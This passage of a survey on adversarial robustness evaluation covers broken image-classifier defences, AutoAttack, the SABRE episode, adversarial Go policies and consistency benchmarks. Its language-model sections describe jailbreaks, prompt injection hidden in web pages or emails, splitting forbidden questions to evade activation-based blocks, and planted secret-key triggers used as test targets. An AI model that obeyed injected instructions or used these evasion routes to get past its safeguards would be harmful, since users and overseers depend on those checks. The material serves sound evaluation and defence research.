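$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

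Averaging over random versions of the defence partly cancels the randomness and leaves a direction that works for most versions. With ten samples, the random error is about a third as large as with one, and Athalye and colleagues found that ten were enough to break a defence that randomly switched off units. The designers of the resizing defence had described a similar attack over many random versions as "computationally impossible". When Athalye and colleagues ran one, accuracy fell to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

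The third way to obscure a gradient is to process the image through a very long chain of calculations, such as a loop that repeatedly adjusts it. The gradient can then shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. BPDA often works here too, and some loops can be avoided by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. The results for several of the defences were:

| Defence | How it obscured the gradient | Accuracy under its designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
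|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | The same | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image, ImageNet | Random, with steps that have no gradient | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Long chain of calculations | 46% | 9% |

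Thermometer encoding with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy in the same tests. The attack used in training was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one, as with the early networks trained on FGSM.

### Signs that an attack is failing

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence may be obscuring its gradients: single-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks; attacks without access to the model's internals do better than attacks with access; attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images; random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss; and raising the perturbation limit does not increase the attack's success.

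The rounding example has at least three of these signs. PGD would stay at 0.70 even if the attacker could change the input to any value, so raising the limit does not help and an unlimited attack fails. But one in eight random inputs between 0.60 and 0.80 falls below 0.625 and changes the answer. The signs were also visible in the published results for thermometer encoding, whose designers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different network.

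A defence can be weak without showing any of the five signs. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of signs might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that defences based on random noise can obscure their gradients without showing these signs.

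*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposed a more direct check of whether an attack is strong enough. The check turns the defended network into a new two-class classifier, built so that an adversarial example definitely exists within the allowed bound. If the attack fails to find one, the reason must be that the attack is too weak, not that the new classifier is robust. An attack that passes may still miss adversarial examples for the original network.

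### Thirteen more defences

Almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still managed to substantially lower the accuracy of all thirteen newer defences they examined from leading conferences, as they reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They contacted the designers of all thirteen, and the designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

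Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. Many of the original tests had used an attack that was called adaptive but had not been fitted to the defence being tested. Often it was an attack that had broken an earlier defence. Other tests had made the attack too complicated. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler, usually ordinary gradient descent with a better-chosen loss.

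Sometimes the original attack had stopped too soon. One defence combined several networks trained to make different mistakes. Its designers tested it with an attack that took ten steps, each a tenth of the allowed distance, so it could reach the edge of the allowed region only if every step went in the same direction. They reported 48% accuracy. Making the steps three times as long reduced this to 26%, taking 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and running the attack three times reduced it to 7%. A different attack, invented after the defence was published, fooled the combined networks on the remaining images.

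Other defences, such as the detector "The Odds are Odd", required more thought to attack. This detector added random noise to an image and checked whether the network's scores changed more than they would for a normal photograph. The longer version of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* explains that standard attacks failed because their images look abnormal in one of two opposite ways. PGD produces images that the network classifies with unusually high confidence, while attacks that look for the smallest possible perturbation produce images so close to the boundary between classes that a little noise changes the label.

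Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose a normal photograph $x_t$ from another class and looked for a perturbed image $x'$ whose scores $z$ matched it:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The detector's designers had reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. It caught 17% of the group's attacks, and none after the group also averaged over the noise. The detector had recognised patterns specific to two popular attacks rather than a general property of adversarial examples.

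A third defence, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately made the gradient useless by keeping only the strongest activations in each layer. Even a tiny change to an image could alter which activations were kept, so the network's output jumped unpredictably. The attack smoothed out these jumps by averaging over 20,000 small random changes, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. This version of the defence also used adversarial training, which would have been more robust by itself.

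These counts do not give a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen to illustrate different ideas. Some of the thirteen also kept part of their robustness. One that averaged predictions over mixtures of images fell from 57% to 43.9%, about the level of the adversarially trained network it was built on. The 2018 result is better evidence of how common the problem was, because it covered all the accepted defences of one type at one conference.

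### A checklist for evaluations

In 2019, between the last two of these studies, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of common mistakes. Its first requirements are a precise threat model, an adaptive attack on the complete defence, and public code with a trained model. Many of the other items check whether the attack itself is working:

| Change to the test | What should happen if the attack works |
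|---|---|
| Take many steps instead of one | The attack succeeds more often |
| Double the number of steps | Nothing, because the attack has already converged |
| Raise the perturbation limit | Success rises, eventually to 100% |
| Allow every pixel value to change by 0.5 | Accuracy is no better than guessing |
| Try at least 10,000 random perturbations per image | They succeed less often than the gradient attack |
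| Remove the defence, or fix its random choices | The attack succeeds |
| Use a new attack on a defence known to be broken | The attack succeeds |

The fourth check is to let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.5 and see whether accuracy falls to the level of guessing. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle. If accuracy stays above guessing, the attack missed adversarial examples that must exist.

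Carlini and colleagues also asked researchers to combine attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half the images and a second attack fools it on the other half. Reporting either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who tries both will succeed every time, so the correct figure is zero.

They warned against following the list mechanically. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences, including adversarial training as Mądry's group had tested it, failed some. They also expected the common mistakes to change over time.

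### A standard set of attacks

According to Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, even researchers who tried to follow this advice could get it wrong. Croce and Hein wanted a test that worked without adjustment, so they built AutoAttack from four attacks that fail in different ways.

Two of the four attacks are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, which the researcher has to choose well. The new versions start with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and continue from the best point found so far.

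The two versions use different losses because the usual one, cross-entropy, can hide the gradient. With two classes, its gradient is proportional to $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If the correct class leads by 20 points, $1-p_y$ is about two billionths. Multiplying every score by ten changes none of the network's answers, but it reduces this factor to about $10^{-87}$, which a computer using standard 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The attack then stops moving, as in the rounding example. Croce and Hein's alternative divides one difference between scores by another, so the multiplication cancels out:

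$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. One CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.3% had 79.7% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of the attack and 41.2% under the version with the new loss.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help. AutoAttack runs the four in order and counts an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds.

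Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that involve no randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one network, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. For 13 networks, the accuracy was lower by more than ten points. No single attack in it would have been enough. One network kept 89.5% accuracy against the cross-entropy version but fell to zero against the version with the new loss, and Square Attack was the most effective on MNIST. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as a replacement for adaptive attacks.

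In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a leaderboard around this test. They fixed the datasets and perturbation limits, ran AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the designers' figures, and published many of the trained networks so that others could attack them. They excluded three types of defence on which standard attacks tend to fail: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that make random choices, and those that run an optimisation loop on each image.

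These restrictions make the scores more comparable, but they exclude some legitimate ideas, including the randomised smoothing used for certificates. Croce and colleagues accepted this limitation because they knew of no standard test that worked reliably for the excluded types. AutoAttack also gives a warning when its result may be unreliable, and the leaderboard accepts results from outside adaptive attacks, such as the one that put MeanSparse in second place. According to *VanillaBench*, RobustBench was still the most widely used benchmark of its kind in 2026.

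### Why a fixed test is not enough

A version of k-Winners-Take-All had a reported accuracy under attack of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and an attack that Tramèr's group designed for the defence reduced it to 0.16%. The group concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

Suppose the defence in the rounding example also subtracts the rounded value from 1, so that 0.75 becomes 0.25, and answers "yes" below 0.4. A program that always treats such steps as if they left the input unchanged would wrongly push 0.70 up to 0.80, and the answer would stay "yes". Someone who had read the code would push the value down instead and succeed at once. Adding this reversal to the program would help only until a defence required a different change.

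Later work automated more of the process. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaced AutoAttack's hand-picked combination with one that a program assembles, but the program still chose from existing attacks. The 2020 argument rules out any such fixed attack, but not an AI agent that reads a defence's code, guesses why standard attacks fail and writes a new one, because that agent would be doing what Tramèr and colleagues did by hand.

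An expert can quickly test a defence by hand. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked.

### Four versions of SABRE

By 2024, anyone proposing a defence could consult the checklist, run AutoAttack and read step-by-step accounts of earlier failures. That year a leading computer security conference, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, accepted SABRE, a defence that filters each image before classifying it. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, showed that its reported robustness came from errors in the attack code. Its designers released three revised versions in response, and he broke each of those too:

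| Version | What was wrong with the test | Carlini's change | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It used BPDA although the defence already had a usable gradient | Removed BPDA | 0% accuracy |
| 2 | A faulty rounding function had a gradient pointing the wrong way | Added BPDA | 0% accuracy, on a network he trained himself |
| 3 | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Left out the rounding while searching | 0% accuracy |
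| 4 | Following the gradient made the classifier more accurate | Put a minus sign before the step size | 4% accuracy |

The third version failed for the same reason as the rounding example. In the first version, BPDA replaced a good gradient with a worse one, which shows that a standard remedy can cause the problem it was designed to solve.

In his talk, Carlini demonstrated a break like the fourth. He did not name the defence, but the details match SABRE. The classifier got 92% of unaltered images right, and its designers' attack raised this to 100% on the images he tested. He changed one character to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%. He had changed only the attack, so the defence had been this weak all along.

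The original paper contained clear warning signs. It reported about 93% accuracy when every pixel value could change by up to 0.5, which no classifier could achieve if tested properly. On a set of speech recordings, accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% under PGD. SABRE's designers replied that the filter removed noise from normal inputs too, and did so more strongly when there was more of it. They accepted that adversarial examples must exist at 0.5 but said that no particular attack was guaranteed to find them. That is true, but it means the 93% accuracy came from a weak attack and is not evidence that the defence works.

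They also disagreed about what "adaptive" meant. SABRE's designers took it to mean choosing the most effective of several standard attacks for each input, and considered attacks designed specifically for SABRE outside their paper's scope. They used AutoAttack, but Croce and Hein had presented it as a complement to adaptive attacks.

Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and an image of the SABRE paper, pointed it to particular passages or figures, and asked what looked suspicious. GPT-4 correctly identified the impossible accuracy at 0.5 and the improvement under attack. SABRE's designers objected that such models make factual errors and should not judge research, but Carlini had checked both answers himself.

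## Worst-case testing beyond image classifiers

Many researchers who test language models, some of whom have also worked on image classifiers, now assume that the attacker knows the defence, as Carlini and colleagues recommended for classifiers in their 2019 checklist. Other items on the checklist are harder to apply, because a chatbot rarely has a single correct answer and its attacker isn't limited to changes of size ε or less. Worst-case testing has also exposed serious weaknesses in Go programs that play far better than any person.

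### From image classifiers to language models

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests and often add filters that check requests and answers. Researchers call an input that gets past these safeguards a jailbreak. A related attack, prompt injection, hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads while working for a user.

Five of the people who built RobustBench, including Francesco Croce, also worked on JailbreakBench (2024), an open benchmark for jailbreaks. Florian Tramèr, who led the 2020 study of adaptive attacks, worked on both JailbreakBench and AgentDojo (2024), which tests agents against prompt injection.

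*PIPETTE* (2026), a defence for agents, assumes an attacker who knows the agent's design and how the defence works. It also points out that security researchers, unlike machine learning researchers, use "adaptive" to describe an attacker who queries a system repeatedly and adjusts to the responses.

*AutoDojo* (2026) makes adaptation part of the benchmark by searching for new attacks on each defence separately. If someone retrains a detector on the attacks from one search, the benchmark searches again. The most robust defences in its tests restricted where an agent could get the details of its actions, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

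Some of the old checks do not work on language models. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, cite the studies by Athalye's and Tramèr's groups and ask which of their lessons still apply. One lesson was to check that an attack with no limit on the perturbation always succeeds. Attacks on language models usually have no such limit, yet automated ones still often failed unless people put in a lot of work. A failed attack is therefore much weaker evidence that the tester has made a mistake.

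Schwinn and colleagues also expected fewer outside researchers to re-test published defences, because attacks on language models take more time and computing power. But adaptive testing in 2025 overturned many published claims about language-model defences, so this prediction looks too pessimistic.

### Why language models are harder to test

Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote the most critical assessment of this work. *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that security problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problem, which is itself still unsolved. The version published at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, is subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

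A computer can check whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded, because the perturbation only has to be within the bound and the label wrong. Harmful chatbot answers have no such precise definition, so researchers usually use another language model to judge them. Many of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can also get a nearly perfect score, because the judge misses the same harmful answers as the filter. Testers must also measure usefulness, since a chatbot can be perfectly safe by refusing every request, but there is no standard test of usefulness comparable to a classifier's accuracy on unperturbed images.

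It is also unclear which attacks should count. Attacks on image classifiers were limited to small perturbations because a larger change, such as replacing a cat with a dog, can change the correct label. A chatbot should never give instructions for building a bomb, whatever the input, so there is no original input for the attacker to stay close to. But allowing every input also allows trivial attacks, such as asking the chatbot to repeat a harmful text that the attacker already has.

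Searching for attacks is harder because text consists of separate tokens, and an attacker cannot move a token slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Rando and colleagues also blame the vast number of possible inputs, but that cannot be the main obstacle. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, an attacker can set each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture to as many as 17 levels, while a 20-token text might draw on a vocabulary of 50,000:

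$$17^{3072}\approx 10^{3780}\qquad\qquad 50{,}000^{20}\approx 10^{94}$$

The set of images is far larger, but PGD searches it easily because the gradient gives a useful direction in which to change every pixel value at once.

As a result, people were better than automated methods at finding jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues support this with a 2024 study. The gap may have narrowed since then, because researchers have built automated attackers that learn from a system's responses.

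Results are hard to reproduce because companies often change their models without announcing it. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of an automated attack from 2023 that worked on several commercial chatbots. Some of the chatbots soon resisted it, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies had made the models more robust or had just blocked that attack.

Some researchers are trying to build models that stay safe even if an attacker retrains them. Nobody would have considered such an attacker in image classification, because the attacker could just train the classifier to be wrong. Testers of these models have to check gradients with respect to the weights as well as the input, and there are often a thousand times as many weights as input values. They also have more settings to choose, so there are more ways to run a weak attack by mistake.

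### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Unlearning means removing the influence of some training data from a finished model. It began as a precise problem. If $A(D)$ is the model that results from training on the data $D$, an unlearning method $U$ removes an example $x$ exactly when

$$U\big(A(D),x\big)\ \overset{d}{=}\ A\big(D\setminus\{x\}\big)$$

The symbol $\overset{d}{=}$ means the two sides have the same probability distribution, which allows for the randomness in training. Retraining from scratch without $x$ meets this condition by definition, and researchers have found other exact methods.

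With language models, developers usually want to remove a whole subject, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can specify exactly which training data to leave out for a subject, because the knowledge is spread over many documents and overlaps with ordinary biology that the model should keep. Even where developers could list the documents, training a second large model without them for comparison would be very expensive.

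Testers therefore try to get the knowledge back out of the model. As with image classifiers, a failed attempt proves little. Rando and colleagues cite several studies which found that a model may be unable to produce information that its weights still contain. Developers have presented unlearning as protection even against someone who has the weights, so a fair test must let the attacker retrain the model or alter its internal activations. Such tests need careful tuning for each unlearning method. Testers must also look for side effects, since unlearning can damage other abilities or make privacy leaks worse.

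### Disagreement about progress, and a proposed remedy

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their argument, including that the problems look harder only because the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. Attackers never had to respect the perturbation bound ε, as Gilmer's group complained in 2018, so losing it may be a sign that the field has matured. Rando and colleagues reply that a field that cannot solve its well-defined problems has little hope of solving vaguer ones.

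Some researchers expect jailbreaks to be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a chatbot should never explain how to build explosives, whereas a classifier must answer "guacamole" for some pictures and not for others. One approach looks for a pattern in the model's internal activations that signals forbidden behaviour, and blocks that behaviour whenever the pattern appears. Rando and colleagues point out that detectors of adversarial images also looked promising until Carlini and Wagner evaded them. An attacker can also split a forbidden question into harmless ones.

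A third view is that companies do not need robust models if they add filters and monitoring. Rando and colleagues accept that this has protected users, but object that outsiders cannot properly test a complicated system whose details are secret. They mention past cases in which keeping researchers out led to serious security failures.

They also concede that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that worst-case security has "barely improved". Their evidence is that attacks still succeed against most models, which does not show how much harder those attacks have become. If current tests are too unreliable to prove progress, they are also too unreliable to rule it out, so the paper's new subtitle claims more than its argument supports.

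Schwinn and colleagues propose making the tests simpler. A benchmark could check for something a program can recognise, such as slurs, without needing a language model to judge harm. Researchers could also train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a hidden input. They would then know that a successful attack exists, as in the 2022 check on attacks against image classifiers. The group also recommends studying fixed versions of openly available models and comparing results on public leaderboards, as RobustBench did. Companies could help by giving researchers access to fixed versions of their commercial models.

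Researchers could end up optimising a proxy again, as they did with small perturbations. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this danger, noting that people, not automated attacks, discovered that minor rewording could get harmful requests past most leading models. They therefore want simple tests to complement realistic ones. Simple tests are probably most useful for improving attack algorithms, which need a clear target, and least useful for deciding whether a product is safe to release.

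They also point out that a filter for a language model has the advantage of being able to read what a request or an answer means, whereas a detector of adversarial images had to look for tiny changes in pixels. These filters have performed well in tests so far.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

If systems become robust as they become more capable, researchers don't need to defend them separately. Greater capability seemed likely to bring robustness in the board game Go, because the best programs play far better than people, attackers can only make legal moves, and the programs learn by playing against copies of themselves that are trying to win.

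Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, took the idea for their attack from adversarial examples, and they cite the 2019 guidelines for the point that even the best image classifiers are vulnerable. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of it. The adversary planned its moves by querying KataGo's neural network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights or gradients.

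Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it had trained on. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked this trick and trained another adversary.

The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo made ten million search steps before each move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary lost to amateurs, so its wins came from a specific weakness in KataGo rather than from greater skill at Go. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

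KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the ring attack to its training games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the type of network was to blame. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

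| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the first row used an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. All the others used new versions of the ring attack. People could hardly tell these versions apart and found all of them easy to avoid, but KataGo had to learn to avoid each one separately.

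In the nine-round experiment, KataGo usually learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to defend against them, which limited how many attacks it could learn from. If the researchers had tested KataGo only against adversaries it had already trained against, they would have concluded that it was nearly secure.

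These results refute the idea that superhuman ability guarantees robustness, even in a game where attackers have few options. Ability can still help, since a program that searches more can be much harder to exploit. The adversary that won 81% of games against a program using 512 search steps won only 4% when the program used 4,096. The programs also learned in similar ways, from games against themselves. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this leaves gaps, because playing only an equal opponent gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents.

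### Test sets made from mistakes

Other researchers looked for natural inputs that models get wrong and turned them into test sets. For ImageNet-A (2019), a group led by Dan Hendrycks collected unaltered photographs and kept only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. They called these "natural adversarial examples". Later models classified most of them correctly.

Adversarial NLI (2019) tested whether a model could determine whether one statement follows from another. Over three rounds, people wrote examples to fool a model, and the researchers trained a stronger model for the next round partly on those examples. Dynabench (2021) turned the method into an online platform, so that a test could become harder as models improved.

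Hendrycks was later a senior author of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of expert-level questions. According to the University of Sydney (2026), its organisers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) instead collects questions that looked easy to people. Students each proposed five that the leading models of October 2025 got wrong.

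Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, test whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ on each independent try, its chances over four tries are

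$$\Pr(\text{right at least once})=1-(1-p)^4,\qquad \Pr(\text{right every time})=p^4$$

For $p = 0.9$, these are 99.99% and 66%, so a benchmark that gives credit for any correct try can hide frequent mistakes.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers on all four tries at each of four variants of a question, the five models averaged 86%. A model with 97% accuracy that made its mistakes at random would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The five models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated in certain groups of questions. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text questions.

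The team tried each question four times on each of five models and started from those that had caused at least one mistake, so these scores do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. A question that every model gets right 97% of the time would still cause at least one mistake in those 20 tries almost half the time. This helps explain how single-try scores can be so high on a test built from failures.

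More capable models were also more consistent. The gap between how often a model got a group right at least once and how often it got it right every time was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the top five models and 80.1 for the least consistent of all 18. These results are more encouraging than those in Go, but the exam is a weaker test because nobody searched for new questions to defeat each model.

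In their introduction, Kelly and colleagues credit their measure of consistency to Yao and colleagues (2024) and cite other recent tests of repeated answers and reworded questions. The introduction does not mention ImageNet-A, Adversarial NLI or Dynabench, so the exam's similarity to those test sets is not evidence that it grew out of adversarial examples research. Google DeepMind has also started a public search for new failures, offering $50,000 in prizes over three weeks to people who find tasks that leading models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

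## Training methods, proofs and protective tools put to other uses

Researchers have used adversarial perturbations to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and adversarial training to make language models safer. Engineers use techniques for proving robustness to check controllers for aircraft and drones. Artists add perturbations to their pictures to protect them, but this has been the least successful of these uses because other people can undo the perturbations.

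### Learning from images without labels

Goodfellow's group had hoped that adversarial training would reduce errors on new, unaltered images. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) adapted the method to unlabelled images, which are much cheaper to collect.

An ordinary attack needs the correct label, because it raises the loss for that label. Virtual adversarial training, or VAT, looks instead for the perturbation that most changes the network's own prediction. Let $p(x,\theta)$ be the list of class probabilities that a network with weights $\theta$ gives for image $x$, and let $D$ measure the difference between two such lists. With the current weights $\hat\theta$ held fixed, VAT finds

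$$\delta_v=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} D\big[p(x,\hat\theta),\,p(x+\delta,\hat\theta)\big]$$

and then trains the network to minimise

$$L_{\text{labelled}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_{x} D\big[p(x,\hat\theta),\,p(x+\delta_v,\theta)\big]$$

The first term is the usual loss on the labelled images. The second term is a sum over all $N$ images, labelled or not, with weight $\alpha$. It penalises the network for changing its prediction between neighbouring images, so the network tends to give the same label to a whole cluster of similar images even if only a few of them are labelled.

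FGSM cannot find $\delta_v$ because the two predictions are identical when there is no perturbation, so $D$ is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. VAT therefore takes a tiny step in a random direction, calculates the gradient there, and uses a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ in that gradient's direction. One such step was enough in practice, and training took at most about three times as much computation as usual.

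*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) compared its method, VAT, with training on random perturbations. With 100 labelled MNIST digits, the error rate was 6.81% for random perturbations and 1.36% for VAT. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the rates were 18.56% and 14.87%. The comparison shows that the direction of the perturbation matters. Some methods based on image generators did slightly better than VAT on MNIST.

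By 2020, methods that use strong but ordinary distortions, such as large colour changes, had overtaken virtual adversarial training (VAT) for learning from unlabelled images. Language researchers continued to use versions of VAT, and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) cites several of them as earlier work.

### Separate statistics for adversarial images

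In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), Xie, Tan and colleagues suspected that adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs partly because of batch normalisation, a common component of convolutional networks. It rescales each feature using its mean and variance over the current batch of images. Adversarial images have different means and variances from unaltered ones, so statistics computed over a mixed batch fit neither.

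Their method, AdvProp, keeps one set of statistics for clean images and another for adversarial images, and shares nearly all the other weights. After training, it discards the adversarial set. The table compares ImageNet accuracy on unaltered images after three kinds of training:

| Network | Ordinary training | Clean and adversarial images, shared statistics | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
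| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

With separate normalization statistics for clean and adversarial images, adversarial training raised the ResNets' accuracy instead of lowering it. EfficientNet-B7, a larger and more accurate network, gained almost as much without separate statistics. Xie and colleagues also used weaker attacks than earlier researchers, changing pixels by no more than four brightness steps, which probably helped.

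The largest gain was on ImageNet-A, the collection of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy there from 37.7% to 44.7%, while adversarial training with shared statistics reached 40.4%.

With a five-step attack, AdvProp needs about seven gradient calculations per batch instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) was an attempt to reduce this computation. The original technique also suits today's vision transformers less well, because they normally use layer normalisation, which does not mix statistics from different images.

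### Robust networks as a starting point

People with few images for a task often start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a practice called transfer learning. More accurate ImageNet networks usually make better starting points. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that robust networks were often better starting points than standard ones, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet.

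Across 12 new classification tasks, the robust networks scored about 5 percentage points higher on average when their features stayed fixed and only a new final layer was trained. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, from 60.1% to 81.2%. When all the weights were retrained, the average gain was less than 1 point, and the CIFAR-100 gain shrank to 3 points.

The two largest gains with fixed features were on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose tiny images have to be enlarged to fit an ImageNet network. The enlarged images have little fine detail, which ordinary networks rely on more than robust ones do. The best training bound for these two datasets was also about ten times as large as for the others. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all 12 datasets to the same small size and enlarged them again, the datasets behaved much more alike. Some of the robust networks' advantage therefore comes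 from the images' low resolution.

Robustness and accuracy both seem to help networks transfer to new tasks. Among networks trained with the same perturbation bound, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better, so robust training improves transfer only when the benefit of robust features outweighs the accuracy lost in getting them.

Most vision projects now start from models trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. The 2020 experiments do not show whether robust versions of those models would transfer better. Neuroscientists still use robust ImageNet networks, as in the 2025 experiments on controlling neurons in monkeys.

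### Similar mathematics with separate origins

VAT and AdvProp came directly from adversarial examples research. Miyato's group said VAT developed from Goodfellow's adversarial training, and Xie's group used PGD to make the training images for AdvProp. Two better-known methods also use minimax optimization, but they have other origins.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator $G$ that turns random numbers $z$ into images and a second network $C$ that estimates the probability that an image is real:

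$$\min_G\max_C\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log C(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\big(1-C(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The success of GANs should not count as a spillover from adversarial examples research, although Goodfellow led the 2014 paper that introduced GANs and had helped to write the 2013 paper on adversarial examples. Training a GAN does not involve searching for a small change to an existing image, and the 2014 paper distinguished the two ideas. Miyato and colleagues also treated GANs as a separate family of methods.

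Sharpness-aware minimisation, introduced in 2020, perturbs the weights of a network instead of its input:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\nu\|_2\le\rho} L(\theta+\nu),\qquad \nu\approx\rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta)}{\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|_2}$$

The approximation on the right is the $\ell_2$ version of FGSM, applied to weights. The two match because maximising a linear approximation of the loss, with a limit on the length of the change, always gives this formula. The method built on much older work suggesting that networks generalise better if their loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It is therefore best seen as a parallel invention, although earlier research on adversarial training may have made the idea easier to find.

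### Training a filter to avoid rare disasters

Researchers concerned about powerful AI systems took up adversarial training because a low average error rate is not enough when one mistake could be catastrophic. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the method on a harmless task. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation that introduced an injury.

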